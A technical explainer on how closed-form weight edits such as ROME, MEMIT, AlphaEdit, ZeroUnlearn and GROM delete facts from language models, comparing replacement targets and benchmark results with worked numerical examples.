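# What to write in place of a fact deleted from a language model by a closed-form edit

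## What is a closed-form deletion edit, and why must it write something?

A closed-form deletion edit removes a fact from a language model by recalculating one or a few of the model's weight matrices. A formula gives the new weights in one step, as the solution to a least-squares problem, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small steps until the output looks right. People may want to delete a fact because it is somebody's home address or because it would help someone do harm. Retraining the model without the text that contains the fact would remove it exactly, but Lin, Yang and colleagues point out in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) that this usually takes too much computation.

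The original formulas were designed to overwrite facts, not delete them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where GPT models store facts and tested its answer by overwriting facts with a method named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts at once, under the name MEMIT. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) then applied both methods to deletion. The formula still needs a new answer to write, but someone deleting a fact doesn't have one ready, as someone correcting a fact would.

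### A layer as a store of keys and values

These methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in the city of" and "Seattle". To test a model for the fact, a tester types the subject and the relation and checks whether the model predicts the answer as the next word.

The model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, called its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. The MLP has two matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a long vector k. The second, W, multiplies k to give Wk, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. The editing methods treat W as a key-value store, where k is the key and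 Wk is the value.

The case for editing this matrix rests on an experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Meng, Bau and colleagues took 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored the original internal states, a few at a time, and measured how far the probability recovered. Apart from the end of the prompt, where recovery was expected, the strongest effect came from the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The model seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle when it processes "Needle".

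ROME and MEMIT therefore take the key at that token. ROME averages it over 50 short random pieces of text placed before the subject, so that the key does not depend on one context. In the Space Needle prompt, the token comes before the words "is located in", so the key can hardly encode them. It mainly encodes the subject, and prompts for other facts about the Space Needle produce nearly the same key, which matters for the neighbouring facts discussed later.

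### The weight change

ROME starts from the assumption that training left W as the best least-squares fit to all the key–value pairs the layer stores. It then looks for a matrix W' that fits the old pairs as well as possible while returning a new value v* for the key k*, exactly. The solution is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the residual, the value the edit must store minus the value the matrix returned before the edit. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of other keys. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix. The denominator is a single number.

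Before the edit, W satisfies WC = B, where B is the sum of vkᵀ over the old pairs. Requiring W'k* = v* adds one term, giving W'C = B + Λ(k*)ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector of Lagrange multipliers. Subtracting the two equations gives W' − W = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Substituting this into W'k* = v* shows that Λ is the residual v* − Wk* divided by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. Multiplying W' by k* then gives v*, because the denominator cancels. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small along directions common among ordinary keys, so the matrix's output for unrelated text barely changes.

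MEMIT handles many facts in one calculation:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix to add to W. K now holds the keys of all the facts being edited, one per column, and R holds their residuals in the same order. C₀ replaces C and is scaled by a weight λ, which sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value of λ.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as making the new pair an equality constraint, which MEMIT relaxes to one more squared error to minimise. MEMIT can therefore fall short of the new value. For one fact in one layer, the formula delivers only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the residual, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. MEMIT partly makes up for this by editing several layers in turn and remeasuring the residual after each one. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers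 3 to 8. The first edit is meant to close a sixth of the residual, the next a fifth of what is left, and so on until the last, which is meant to close all that remains. Meng and colleagues suspect that ROME's hard constraint explains why, with few edits, its new answers hold up better than MEMIT's when the question is rephrased.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a projection matrix P in its calculation so that the change maps every key on a list of preserved knowledge to zero, which means (W + ΔP)k = Wk for each of those keys. This protection is approximate because the method treats eigenvalues below 10⁻² as zero. The formula still contains the residual, so AlphaEdit also needs a target.

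### Where the replacement target enters

These formulas take a vector v*, not a word such as "Paris" or "dummy", and someone has to find that vector before applying them. ROME and MEMIT do not find it in closed form.

ROME finds v* by gradient descent. It runs the model on the prompt with all weights frozen, but replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z. It then adjusts z to make the replacement target as probable as possible across the random prefixes. A second term in the objective penalises any shift in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. The final z becomes v*, and the formula then updates the weights.

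MEMIT runs the same kind of search for a vector δ to add to the hidden state at the last layer it edits. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives the standard settings for GPT-J as at most 25 steps and a δ capped at 0.75 times the length of the original hidden state. The search may not fully reach a target that needs a longer δ, whatever the formula does afterwards. The searches also take time, and MEMIT needed 7.44 hours for 10,000 facts in an implementation that ran the searches one after another.

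So the choice of replacement affects the edit only through v*. Changing the target from "Paris" to "dummy" leaves ROME's k*, C and W the same and changes only the residual. (In MEMIT, the later layers' keys also change slightly because the earlier layers have already been edited.) This made the methods easy to adapt. Patil and colleagues kept the editors and swapped the objective, which could be a meaningless word, a refusal, a wrong answer or one of several others.

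Newer methods drop the search but still need a target. *GROM* (2026) uses no gradients, but its central condition is (W + P)X ≈ WX + D, where X holds the inputs to forget, P is the change to the weights, and D is a shift in the output that the designer must choose. Lin and colleagues set the new value directly, for instance to the internal representation of the end-of-text token.

### Why the edit cannot leave a blank

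A weight matrix returns a vector for every key of the right length, whether or not anyone stored something under that key. It can't return an empty result, as a database does when someone queries a deleted row. Even after a deletion, the Space Needle's key will reach the matrix whenever someone types the name.

The same problem arises at the model's output. A softmax function exponentiates each word's score and divides by the total, so the probabilities always add up to one. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. Reducing an answer with that probability to zero moves 27 percentage points of probability to other words. Even if the objective only lowers the old answer's probability and names no replacement, optimisation still produces a particular v* and a particular new distribution, which the designer has not specified.

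As a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, let W = [2, 0; 0, 1] (rows separated by a semicolon), and let the Space Needle's key be k* = (1, 0). The old value is then Wk* = (2, 0). Suppose the first coordinate pushes towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris".

Writing zeros means setting v* = (0, 0). The residual is then (−2, 0), the denominator is 1, and the formula gives W' = [0, 0; 0, 1]. Writing "Paris" instead means setting v* = (0, 3), which makes the residual (−2, 3) and gives W' = [0, 0; 3, 1]. In both cases the first column of W' is the new value. A second key, (0, 1), returns (0, 1) before and after either edit because it is orthogonal to k*, but keys that overlap with k* will return different values.

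Writing the zero vector is as much a choice as writing any other vector. The hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and the contributions of every attention and MLP block up to that point, and the edit sets one of those contributions to zero. Suppose the other terms add up to (1, 0.5) in the same two coordinates, and the model picks between only two words by applying the softmax directly to the sum. A real model takes several more steps in between, but the same point holds.

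| Value for k* | Edited matrix | Sum with the other contributions | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), no edit | [2, 0; 0, 1] | (3, 0.5) | 92% |
| (0, 0) | [0, 0; 0, 1] | (1, 0.5) | 62% |
| (−0.5, 0) | [−0.5, 0; 0, 1] | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| (0, 3) | [0, 0; 3, 1] | (1, 3.5) | 8% |

After the zero edit, "Seattle" is still the most likely answer. To make the answers equally likely, the edit has to write (−0.5, 0), and choosing that vector requires knowing what the rest of the network contributes. MEMIT's softer formula removes less of the fact. With C₀ also set to the identity, a target of zero yields the value (1, 0), half of the old one, and "Seattle" still has a probability of 82%.

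Real models appear to spread facts out in this way. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP layer in their noise experiment, the effect was generally negligible, and they had to restore ten layers at a time to see a clear recovery. Zeroing one layer's output would therefore probably leave much of a fact intact. ROME can edit only one layer because its search finds a v* strong enough to override the others.

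### Test sets and measures

Most of the comparisons in later sections use three collections of facts.

CounterFact, released with ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a true fact, a false alternative of the same type, two rephrasings, and ten neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects that share the same relation and true answer. If the fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a neighbourhood prompt might be about the location of the Louvre, which is also in Paris.

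The second collection, zsRE, goes back to *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which recast the extraction of facts from text as question answering. In the editing version, each record contains a question, a rephrasing of it and a random unrelated fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that testing the extra fact is a poor way to detect damage because the fact is unrelated.

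Patil and colleagues tested deletion on GPT-J and kept only facts that the model already answered correctly and whose answer is a single token, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. These are public facts that are easy to check, such as capitals and birthplaces. The results may not carry over to a phone number, which is several tokens long.

The TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Since the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can also train a reference model without any data about the ones to be forgotten. The benchmark remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). However, it tests the removal of facts learned in fine-tuning,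 not pretraining. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods that train the weights, and found that editing seemed to do better on facts from pretraining, while the basic unlearning methods did better on facts from fine-tuning.

The main measure of recoverability is leakage, the share of deleted answers that appear among a fixed number of guesses drawn from the edited model. Patil and colleagues mostly allow 20 guesses, because a thief may get several attempts at a password, and a person who asked for her work address to be deleted would not want it to appear on a list of 20. The guesses come from rephrased questions or from the model's intermediate layers. In their first tests, allowing more than 20 guesses increased leakage only slightly.

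They measure damage as the change in accuracy after an edit, on 100 random facts and, for CounterFact, on the neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts cover facts that share the edited fact's relation and answer, but not other facts about the same subject, which share its key. They also report a Rewrite Score, which measures how far the edit moved the probability it was meant to change. A score of 1 means that a named target has become certain or, where the aim was only to lower the old answer's probability, that this probability has reached zero. Scores for different targets therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

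TOFU has two measures, and both use a Truth Ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with a correction for length. The first measure, Model Utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the answer's probability, its overlap with the reference wording and a rescaled Truth Ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. One very low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 and a harmonic mean of 0.31.

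Forget Quality measures whether the edited model resembles a reference model that never saw the data. Maini and colleagues compare the two models' distributions of Truth Ratios on the forgotten questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. Forget Quality is the p-value of that test. A low value means that the two models are easy to tell apart, but a high value means only that the test found no difference. The test can miss a difference when there are few questions, and the smallest TOFU task has only 40, compared with 400 in the largest.

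## What can be written in place of a deleted fact?

The replacements fall into two groups. Some edits raise the probability of a chosen string, such as a wrong answer, "dummy" or "I don't know". Others change the distribution over next words without specifying a replacement, either by lowering the probability of the old answer or by making all words equally likely. All of these are targets for the model's output, whereas Lin and colleagues write an internal state.

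### How the search takes a new target

The loss that ROME's search minimises over trial vectors z has two parts:

L(z) = A(z) + βK(z)

A(z) measures how far the model's answer is from the replacement target. K(z) penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", and β sets the weight of that penalty. Only A(z) depends on the target.

For a question x and a named string d, A(z) is −log p(d | x), which falls to zero as d becomes certain. If the string has several tokens, its probability is a product, so the loss is a sum with one term per token:

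−log p(d | x) = −log p(d₁ | x) − log p(d₂ | x, d₁) − …

Each term is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the target. The first token usually contributes most because it competes directly with the old answer, whereas a later token such as "know" is already likely after "I don't".

Meng and colleagues stop the search after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss falls to 0.05 or lower. For a named string, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, provided K(z) is close to zero. With maximum entropy, however, A(z) is minus an entropy and is never above zero, so the same rule would stop the search before its first step. Anyone who changes the objective therefore has to check the stopping rule too.

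K(z) can also interfere with the deletion. If the fact is that somebody is a nurse, the reply to the prompt "This person is a" is the fact that the edit should delete, and K(z) penalises the search for changing that reply.

### Targets that name a string

A counterfactual target is a specific wrong answer of the right type. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) calls this error injection. In its example, the model used to complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain", and the edit maximises the probability of "Sweden" instead. Meng and colleagues took CounterFact's false answers from the answers other records give for the same relation, so a question about an athlete's sport gets another sport. Patil and colleagues included these false answers only for comparison, since no developer would want a model to answer sensitive questions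 wrongly.

Hase and colleagues also tried a less arbitrary wrong answer, though they were studying where to edit, not how to delete. They added noise to the subject's name, recorded the model's prediction, and used it as the target for the prompt without noise. Because the noise obscures the subject, this prediction may be close to what the model would have output if it had never been trained on the fact.

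Patil and colleagues treat the meaningless word "dummy" and the refusal "I don't know" as two versions of an empty response. They used "dummy" in their main experiments because it protected the deleted answers better.

*Editing as Unlearning* argues for refusals. After a successful deletion, a model should respond as it does to questions whose answers it never saw, and developers usually train chat models to say they don't know in such cases. The argument is weaker for a model such as GPT-J, which has no such training and is more likely to complete an unfamiliar prompt with a guess.

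A refusal can come from a stock list or be written for the question. When *Editing as Unlearning* used random refusals from a stock list as targets, the edited models sometimes gave misleading answers or failed to mention the people and things in the question. The paper's remedy is to give the model instructions and examples before the edit and have it write its own refusal to each question.

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) replace the fact with what they call an avoidant answer, which acknowledges the topic without revealing the fact. They had GPT-4 write these answers for TOFU's invented authors. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it knew nothing about the author but could mention something related that it did know, such as another author. They also asked for the shortest possible answers, with no follow-up questions or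 offers of further help. They wanted short targets because researchers have mostly tested editing methods on short strings and because long ones take more computation. They also suspected that a wordy, indirect target would specify less precisely what the model should forget.

### Three replacements for one answer

One TOFU question asks for the title of one of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's most popular books. The original answer names *Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity*, a book on leadership. Hossain and Kagal prepared three replacements.

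| Target | What the edited model should answer | Length | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | "dummy" | 1 word | The same word for every question |
| Incorrect | *Culinary Delights: The Spice of Life*, a book about cooking | 20 words | A wrong answer supplied with TOFU |
| Avoidant | "I don't have any information on Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books", then a mention of *Pride and Prejudice* | 26 words | GPT-4 |

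The incorrect answer keeps the rough form of the original but changes both the title and the genre. An edit that writes this answer teaches the model that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes about cooking, which is not necessary for removing the title.

The avoidant answer contains a true statement about Jane Austen, but its first half is a disclaimer of all knowledge of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books, although the question was about one title. That disclaimer is appropriate when the aim is to delete everything about the author, as in TOFU, but it is false if the edit should remove a single title and leave the others.

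The targets also differ in how much a single value vector has to do. For the avoidant answer, it has to make the model produce all 26 words. Many of those words need little help from the vector because fluent English is fairly predictable, but "Pride" is not an obvious continuation of a sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

### Targets that name no string

The erasure objective minimises p(y | x), where y is the original answer. In the university example, it lowers the probability of "Spain" but does not specify a replacement.

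Lowering the probability that the answer comes next only makes sense if the model was about to produce it. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known if GPT-J produced the answer anywhere in its first 36 tokens. That gave them 652 facts, but they ran erasure only on the 489 where the answer had at least a 2% probability of coming next, so that there was something to erase. In the other quarter, GPT-J knew the answer but was likely to write something else first, perhaps "the city of".

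The probability of a longer answer, such as a phone number, is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so an edit can bring the product close to zero just by making the first part unlikely. Someone who already knows the first digits and types them in might still get the rest.

Patil and colleagues also tested the Head Projection defence, a version of erasure based on rank. It penalises the edit until the old answer's probability is at least a set margin below that of the k-th most likely word. After that, the penalty does not push the probability any lower.

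The maximum-entropy objective spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread and is highest when every word is equally likely. Patil and colleagues apply the objective to intermediate layers as well as to the final output, by means of the logit lens. This technique takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into word scores. The result is the distribution the model would give if it stopped at that layer. With n layers, and pₗ(w) for the probability of word w at layer l, the search minimises

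A(z) = (1/n) Σₗ Σ_w pₗ(w) log pₗ(w)

which is minus the average entropy. For GPT-J, they used layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, all of which come after layer 6, where ROME makes its edit. These are the layers where one of their extraction tests worked best, plus all the later ones. The final output is one of 15 distributions in the average and so contributes only a fifteenth of the objective.

### A worked example

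Suppose a model with a five-word vocabulary completes the prompt "The capital of Spain is". The table shows its probability distribution before the edit and after four kinds of replacement. For the two named targets, we assume the search ends with the target at a probability of 0.95. We also assume that words that do not appear in the objective keep the same proportions to one another.

| Word | Before | Counterfactual "Lisbon" | "dummy" | Erasure | Maximum entropy |
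|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Barcelona | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lisbon | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| I | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| dummy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.58 | 2.32 |

Erasure removes Madrid's probability of 0.70 and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 0.30, which raises Barcelona from 0.15 to 0.50. The edited model now gives Barcelona as the capital of Spain, even though the edit did not name a replacement. With either named target, Madrid becomes unlikely but remains the second most probable word.

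The rescaling is an assumption, and real edits need not follow it. The erasure objective depends only on Madrid's probability, so a distribution that puts all the probability on "dummy" satisfies it just as well, and the result depends on how the search proceeds. If gradient descent acted directly on the scores that go into the softmax, it would lower Madrid's score and raise every other word's score in proportion to its current probability. One step of ten times the gradient of log p(Madrid) would reduce Madrid's probability to 0.03 and raise Barcelona's to 0.64, compared with 0.48 under rescaling. But the search adjusts a vector deep inside the network, where "Madrid" and "Barcelona" probably share features, such as being Spanish cities. Lowering one may therefore lower the other, and Lisbon might become the most probable answer.

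A real vocabulary is much larger. With 50,000 words, roughly the number in GPT-J, maximum entropy gives each word a probability of 0.00002, and the entropy is 15.6 bits. Madrid, Barcelona and Lisbon each drop from 0.20 in the toy example to almost nothing, and the model's next token will most likely be a fragment of a word or something unrelated to the question. The larger vocabulary affects erasure less, because under rescaling the former runner-up comes first however many other words there are.

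A large vocabulary also makes entropy a poor guide to whether the old answer still stands out. Suppose the search leaves Madrid with a probability of 0.1% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 49,999 words. The entropy is then within 0.005 bits of its maximum, but Madrid is still 50 times as likely as any other word.

For named strings, the starting probability matters. Raising Lisbon from 0.10 to 0.95 multiplies its odds by about 170. Raising "dummy" from 0.01 to 0.95 multiplies its odds by about 1,900, and in a real vocabulary "dummy" might start at one in a million, which makes the factor 19 million. A wrong answer of the right type starts out more likely, so the search can probably reach it with a smaller change to the value.

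ROME reached all these targets in GPT-J. Patil and colleagues report Rewrite Scores on CounterFact between 98.7% and 99.7% for the counterfactual, "dummy", "I don't know", erasure and maximum entropy. ROME worked less well in Llama-2-7B, where the scores for the counterfactual and "dummy" were only about 75%, while erasure and maximum entropy stayed above 98%. It may be easier to lower one word's probability than to make another word nearly certain, though the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

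### How the targets differ in kind

| Target | Length | Same for every fact? | True or false? | What a user reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A name or a full sentence | No | False | An ordinary answer |
| "dummy" | One word | Yes | Neither | A meaningless word |
| "I don't know" | Three words | Yes | True if the deletion worked | An ordinary refusal |
| Avoidant answer | One or two sentences | No | True if the deletion worked and the disclaimer is not too broad | A refusal with a change of subject |
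| Erasure | Not set | No, it depends on the other likely words | Often false | Whatever word comes out on top |
| Maximum entropy | Not set | Yes | Neither | A more or less random token |

A target that suits every fact takes little work to prepare, whereas fact-specific targets must come from a source such as a list of false answers, GPT-4 or the edited model itself. A shared target also lets an editor combine requests. *Editing as Unlearning* joins several questions into one prompt and gives them a single refusal, which would make no sense if each question needed its own wrong answer. The value vectors still differ from subject to subject, even when the target is the same.

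Refusals are harder to judge as true or false than the other targets, because "I don't know" is a statement about the model. It is false if the weights still hold the answer and a rephrased question brings it out. "Lisbon" as the capital of Spain is false regardless of what the model stores.

Maximum entropy and erasure, the two objectives that don't specify a replacement string, give the designer less control over what users see. Maximum entropy applies only to the next token, so the model generates a random first token and then continues normally from it. Erasure usually leaves a readable answer, but nobody has checked it in advance, and it could identify another real person or address.

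The targets also differ in what the editor has to know. An editor who erases a phone number by lowering its probability needs the number itself. An editor who writes a counterfactual needs to know only that the answer is a phone number. If the target is "dummy", a refusal or maximum entropy, the editor needs only the question, so a company could act on a deletion request without collecting the private detail again.

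## Can the edit aim at an internal state instead of an answer?

A designer can specify the new value directly instead of naming a string, but then has to decide which vector is harmless. ZeroUnlearn (Lin et al., ICML 2026) uses the state that the model forms for its end-of-text token as the new value. *GROM* adds a shift to the old value, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reverses the old value's direction.

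### ZeroUnlearn's objective and solution

ZeroUnlearn looks for an edited matrix W̃ that makes the sum of three terms small:

‖M_fᵀW̃K_f‖² + ‖W̃K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W̃K₀ − M₀‖²

K_f holds the keys of the facts to delete, one per column, and M_f = WK_f holds the values the layer returned for them before the edit. M_n holds the neutral state that should replace those values. K₀ and M₀ = WK₀ hold the keys and values of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, for which the layer's output should stay the same.

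The last two terms alone would amount to MEMIT with a new target, and the first term is the addition. The entries of M_fᵀW̃K_f are the dot products between old and new values, so the first term is zero when every new value is orthogonal to every old one. An edit that only moves a value towards a target can leave part of the fact behind. In the Space Needle example from the first section, moving halfway from (2, 0) to (0, 3) gives (1, 1.5), which still pushes towards "Seattle".

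Lin and colleagues make the first term exactly zero. They take the singular value decomposition M_fᵀ = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the old values. The matrix P = I − VVᵀ removes the part of any vector that lies in that span. The edit multiplies the old matrix W from the left to give W̃ = DW, where D must have the form PD̃. M_fᵀW̃ is therefore zero for any D̃, because M_fᵀP = 0.

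Two terms remain, and the method adds a third, ‖DW − W‖², to keep the change small. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint gives

D = P(A + W)Wᵀ(W(B + I)Wᵀ)⁻¹

where A = M_nK_fᵀ + M₀K₀ᵀ and B = K_fK_fᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ. This is hard to interpret as it stands. Substituting M_f for WK_f and M₀ for WK₀, and using PM_f = 0, turns it into

D = P + PM_nM_fᵀ(M_fM_fᵀ + G)⁻¹, with G = M₀M₀ᵀ + WWᵀ

The first part removes the old directions from the layer's output. The second adds the neutral state in proportion to how closely the output resembles one of the old values.

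For a single fact with old value m and neutral state n, the new value is Pn multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = mᵀG⁻¹m. The new value therefore falls short of Pn, as in MEMIT, and here the shortfall is probably large. Llama-3.2-3B has hidden states of 3,072 dimensions, so the average of s over the 100,000 background values is at most 3,072/100,000, or about 0.03. If a forgotten value is typical, the formula writes only about 3% of the neutral state, and the layer returns something close to zero. This estimate assumes that the code weights the terms as the equations do. Values at subject tokens may also be less typical than those in the background sample.

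The experiments fit this reading. Lin and colleagues ran ZeroUnlearn on Llama-3.2 with the states for end-of-text, "I don't know." and "Hello." as targets. On CounterFact, the old answer survived in 0.4%, 1.0% and 0.2% of cases, and on zsRE in 27.9%, 27.0% and 27.1%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Leaving out the neutral state raised the zsRE figure by 2.2 points on Llama-3.2, 3.4 on Llama-3.1 and 0.3 on Qwen-3, also within the variation, so the projector seems to account for most of the forgetting.

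### Results with fifty facts

In the main tests, Lin and colleagues deleted 50 random facts at a time and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the average percentages for Qwen-3-4B. A successful edit lowers the scores in the old-answer and rephrased columns and leaves those in the neighbourhood and unrelated-fact columns unchanged.

| Edit | CounterFact: old answer | Rephrased | Neighbourhood prompts | zsRE: old answer | Rephrased | Unrelated fact |
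|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 27.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The paper defines the old-answer score as the average probability of the original answer, but the CounterFact figures look like the percentage of facts whose original answer survived. On Llama-3.2, for example, ZeroUnlearn scores 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.80, which is exactly what ten runs of 50 facts would produce if one answer survived in each of two runs and none survived in the other eight. *GROM*, which reuses the same test code, also describes the score as a percentage of prompts.

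If so, Qwen-3 correctly answered only 72 of the 500 CounterFact prompts before any edit, and would not have stated most of the "deleted" facts anyway. MEMIT left four of the 72 correct answers in place, AlphaEdit three and ZeroUnlearn none. ZeroUnlearn reduced accuracy on neighbourhood prompts by about a quarter, and the other two hardly reduced it.

ROME's row is odd because Patil and colleagues got nearly complete rewrites with it on GPT-J, whereas here it changed almost nothing. The result may reflect how the test applied a single-fact method to 50 facts more than it reflects ROME itself.

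The zsRE results are much weaker. After ZeroUnlearn, Qwen-3 and both Llama models retain about four fifths of their original scores. On MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions that the paper splits into single facts, Qwen-3's score falls from 29.2 to 23.0. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, Llama-3.2's score falls from about 39 to between 34 and 36, depending on the difficulty level. The drops may be small because answers in these sets are often longer. If the test supplies the first tokens of an answer and then scores the next one, the model can get many tokens right without knowing the fact.

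Fluency barely changed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, went from 11.21 to 11.19 on Qwen-3 in the CounterFact test. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the old answers less likely, raised perplexity above 1,000.

Lin and colleagues also plotted the layer's outputs in two dimensions. After ZeroUnlearn, the forgotten facts form a separate cluster from the original ones, while after MEMIT and AlphaEdit the two groups overlap. The researchers take this separation as evidence that the information is gone. But the constraint forces the new values to be orthogonal to the old ones, so the plot confirms that the formula worked as intended at that layer. It does not show whether other layers still contain the fact.

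### Does the projector avoid a trade-off?

Lin and colleagues say the projector lets them "elegantly avoid the trade-off" between forgetting and the model's capacity. The orthogonality term disappears from the objective only because it has become a hard constraint on the remaining terms. Two consequences follow from the paper's equations, though its experiments do not isolate either.

The constraint M_fᵀD = 0 affects even keys unrelated to the deleted facts, because it implies that M_fᵀDWk = 0 for every key k. The output of each edited layer therefore has no component along the old values, at any token of any text. If a retained value m₀ has such a component, the closest the edited layer can come to m₀ is Pm₀, so the utility term can't reach zero.

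Suppose keys have three coordinates and W = [2, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1]. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0, 0), with value (2, 0), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0, 0, 1), with value (1, 1). The two keys are orthogonal, so ROME with C set to the identity changes the Space Needle's value and leaves the market's unchanged. ZeroUnlearn sets the first coordinate of both values to zero, so the market's value no longer pushes the model towards "Seattle" either. The edit depends only on the layer's output, so it can't treat two subjects differently if their keys produce the same value.

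This would explain why performance drops on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which share the deleted fact's answer, and why zsRE, whose extra question is about something unrelated, shows almost no damage. The effect may even help the deletion. For the Llama models, Lin and colleagues edit middle layers that matter most at the last token of the prompt, because editing the early layers, where the subject's last token matters most, harmed general abilities. The keys still come from the subject, but the projector also acts at the last token.

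The second consequence is a limit on the number of facts. P has rank d − r, where d is the dimension of the layer's output and r is the number of linearly independent old values. With 50 facts, Llama-3.2-3B keeps at least 3,022 of its 3,072 directions, but with 1,000 it could lose almost a third. With 3,072 independent values, P is the zero matrix, and so are D and W̃, so the layer outputs zero for every input.

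Lin and colleagues argue from the rank formula that the method suits small sets, and they recommend another version for large ones. That version adds a matrix to W instead of multiplying W by one, protects the background keys with a projector, and makes orthogonality a penalty again, so old directions no longer vanish for every key. It has a closed-form solution, but computing it requires a matrix with d⁴ entries, about 9 × 10¹³ for d = 3,072, so they use gradient descent instead, including in their comparison at 1,000 facts.

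Outside tests also suggest this, though not conclusively. *GROM* tests ZeroUnlearn on TOFU with the same optimised values as the other editors. Deleting 5% of TOFU's authors (200 questions) from Llama-2-7B lowered Model Utility from 0.62 to 0.51, and deleting 10% (400 questions) from Llama-3.2-1B lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. AlphaEdit, which has no such projector on the output side, scored 0.61 and 0.50 after the same deletions. The smaller model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so 400 independent values would use up about a fifth of them.

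### GROM's shift

ZeroUnlearn specifies where the value should end up. GROM specifies how far and in which direction it should move. (The paper writes P for the update and D for the shift. Below they are Δ and T, to keep them apart from ZeroUnlearn's matrices.) With X_r for the keys of N_r retained tokens and X_f for those of N_f tokens to forget, the aim is ΔX_r ≈ 0 and ΔX_f ≈ T. GROM minimises

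(w_r/N_r)‖ΔX_r‖² + (w_f/N_f)‖ΔX_f − T‖² + μ‖Δ‖²

where w_r and w_f weight retention against forgetting, and μ penalises large updates. Half the derivative with respect to Δ is

(w_r/N_r)ΔX_rX_rᵀ + (w_f/N_f)(ΔX_f − T)X_fᵀ + μΔ

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in Δ gives ΔH = (w_f/N_f)TX_fᵀ, with

H = (w_r/N_r)X_rX_rᵀ + (w_f/N_f)X_fX_fᵀ + μI

Because μ is positive, H has an inverse, and the unique solution is

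Δ = (w_f/N_f)TX_fᵀH⁻¹

This formula has the same form as MEMIT's, with T in place of the residuals. The methods differ in where T comes from and which keys they use. GROM normally takes a key at every token of the answer, not only at the end of the subject's name, so it can work on running text as well as facts split into subject, relation and answer.

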